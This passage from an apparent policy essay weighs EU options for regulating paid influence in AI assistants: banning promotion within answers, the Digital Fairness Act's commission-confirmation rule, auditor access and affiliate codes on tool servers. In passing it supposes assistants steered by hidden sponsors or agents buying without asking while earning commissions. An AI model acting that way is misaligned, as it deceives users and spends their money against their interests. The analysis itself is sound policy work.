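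The objection is weaker against a ban on promotion within answers, because companies could still sell separate, labeled ads, as OpenAI says it does. A ban would also avoid the problem of where to put the label when an auction influences every word. But it would be hard to enforce, because the regulator would have to distinguish paid recommendations from honest ones. Sponsors could also respond by paying to influence the model's training, where their influence is harder to detect.

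The Digital Fairness Act's rule on conflicts allows commissions but requires the user's confirmation. Suppose an agent buys 30 household items a month and earns a commission on 24 of them. Its user gets 24 nearly identical requests and may start approving them out of habit. People who can't afford a subscription agent would get most of these interruptions. A monthly statement of commissions, with a confirmation only when a cheaper equivalent exists, would mean fewer interruptions, but the operator would then decide what counts as equivalent.

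Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies also argued to the Commission that existing EU law covers these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, which says the argument has "surface appeal". The argument is largely right about a sponsor hidden in the system prompt, which the directive can already apply to. It is less convincing about an agent that buys without asking, since neither the DSA nor the AI Act has specific rules for a purchasing agent with a conflict of interest.

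Auditor access would help enforce existing rules, because outsiders can't check a promise of answer independence without logs and earlier versions of the model. The DSA's yearly audits are a start, but they check compliance with the DSA, which doesn't require answer independence. Wider access would cost money and could expose private chats and trade secrets. Having auditors work inside the company, with names removed from the chats, would reduce the privacy risk, though people often identify themselves in what they type.

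Audits of this kind suit a few large companies but would be impractical for the open tool servers that Pouryousef and colleagues surveyed, many of which may belong to small developers in other countries. Regulators could instead require the largest assistants to show users any paid items that a server declares and to check for undeclared affiliate codes. Server owners who wanted to reach those users would then have a reason to declare their commissions.
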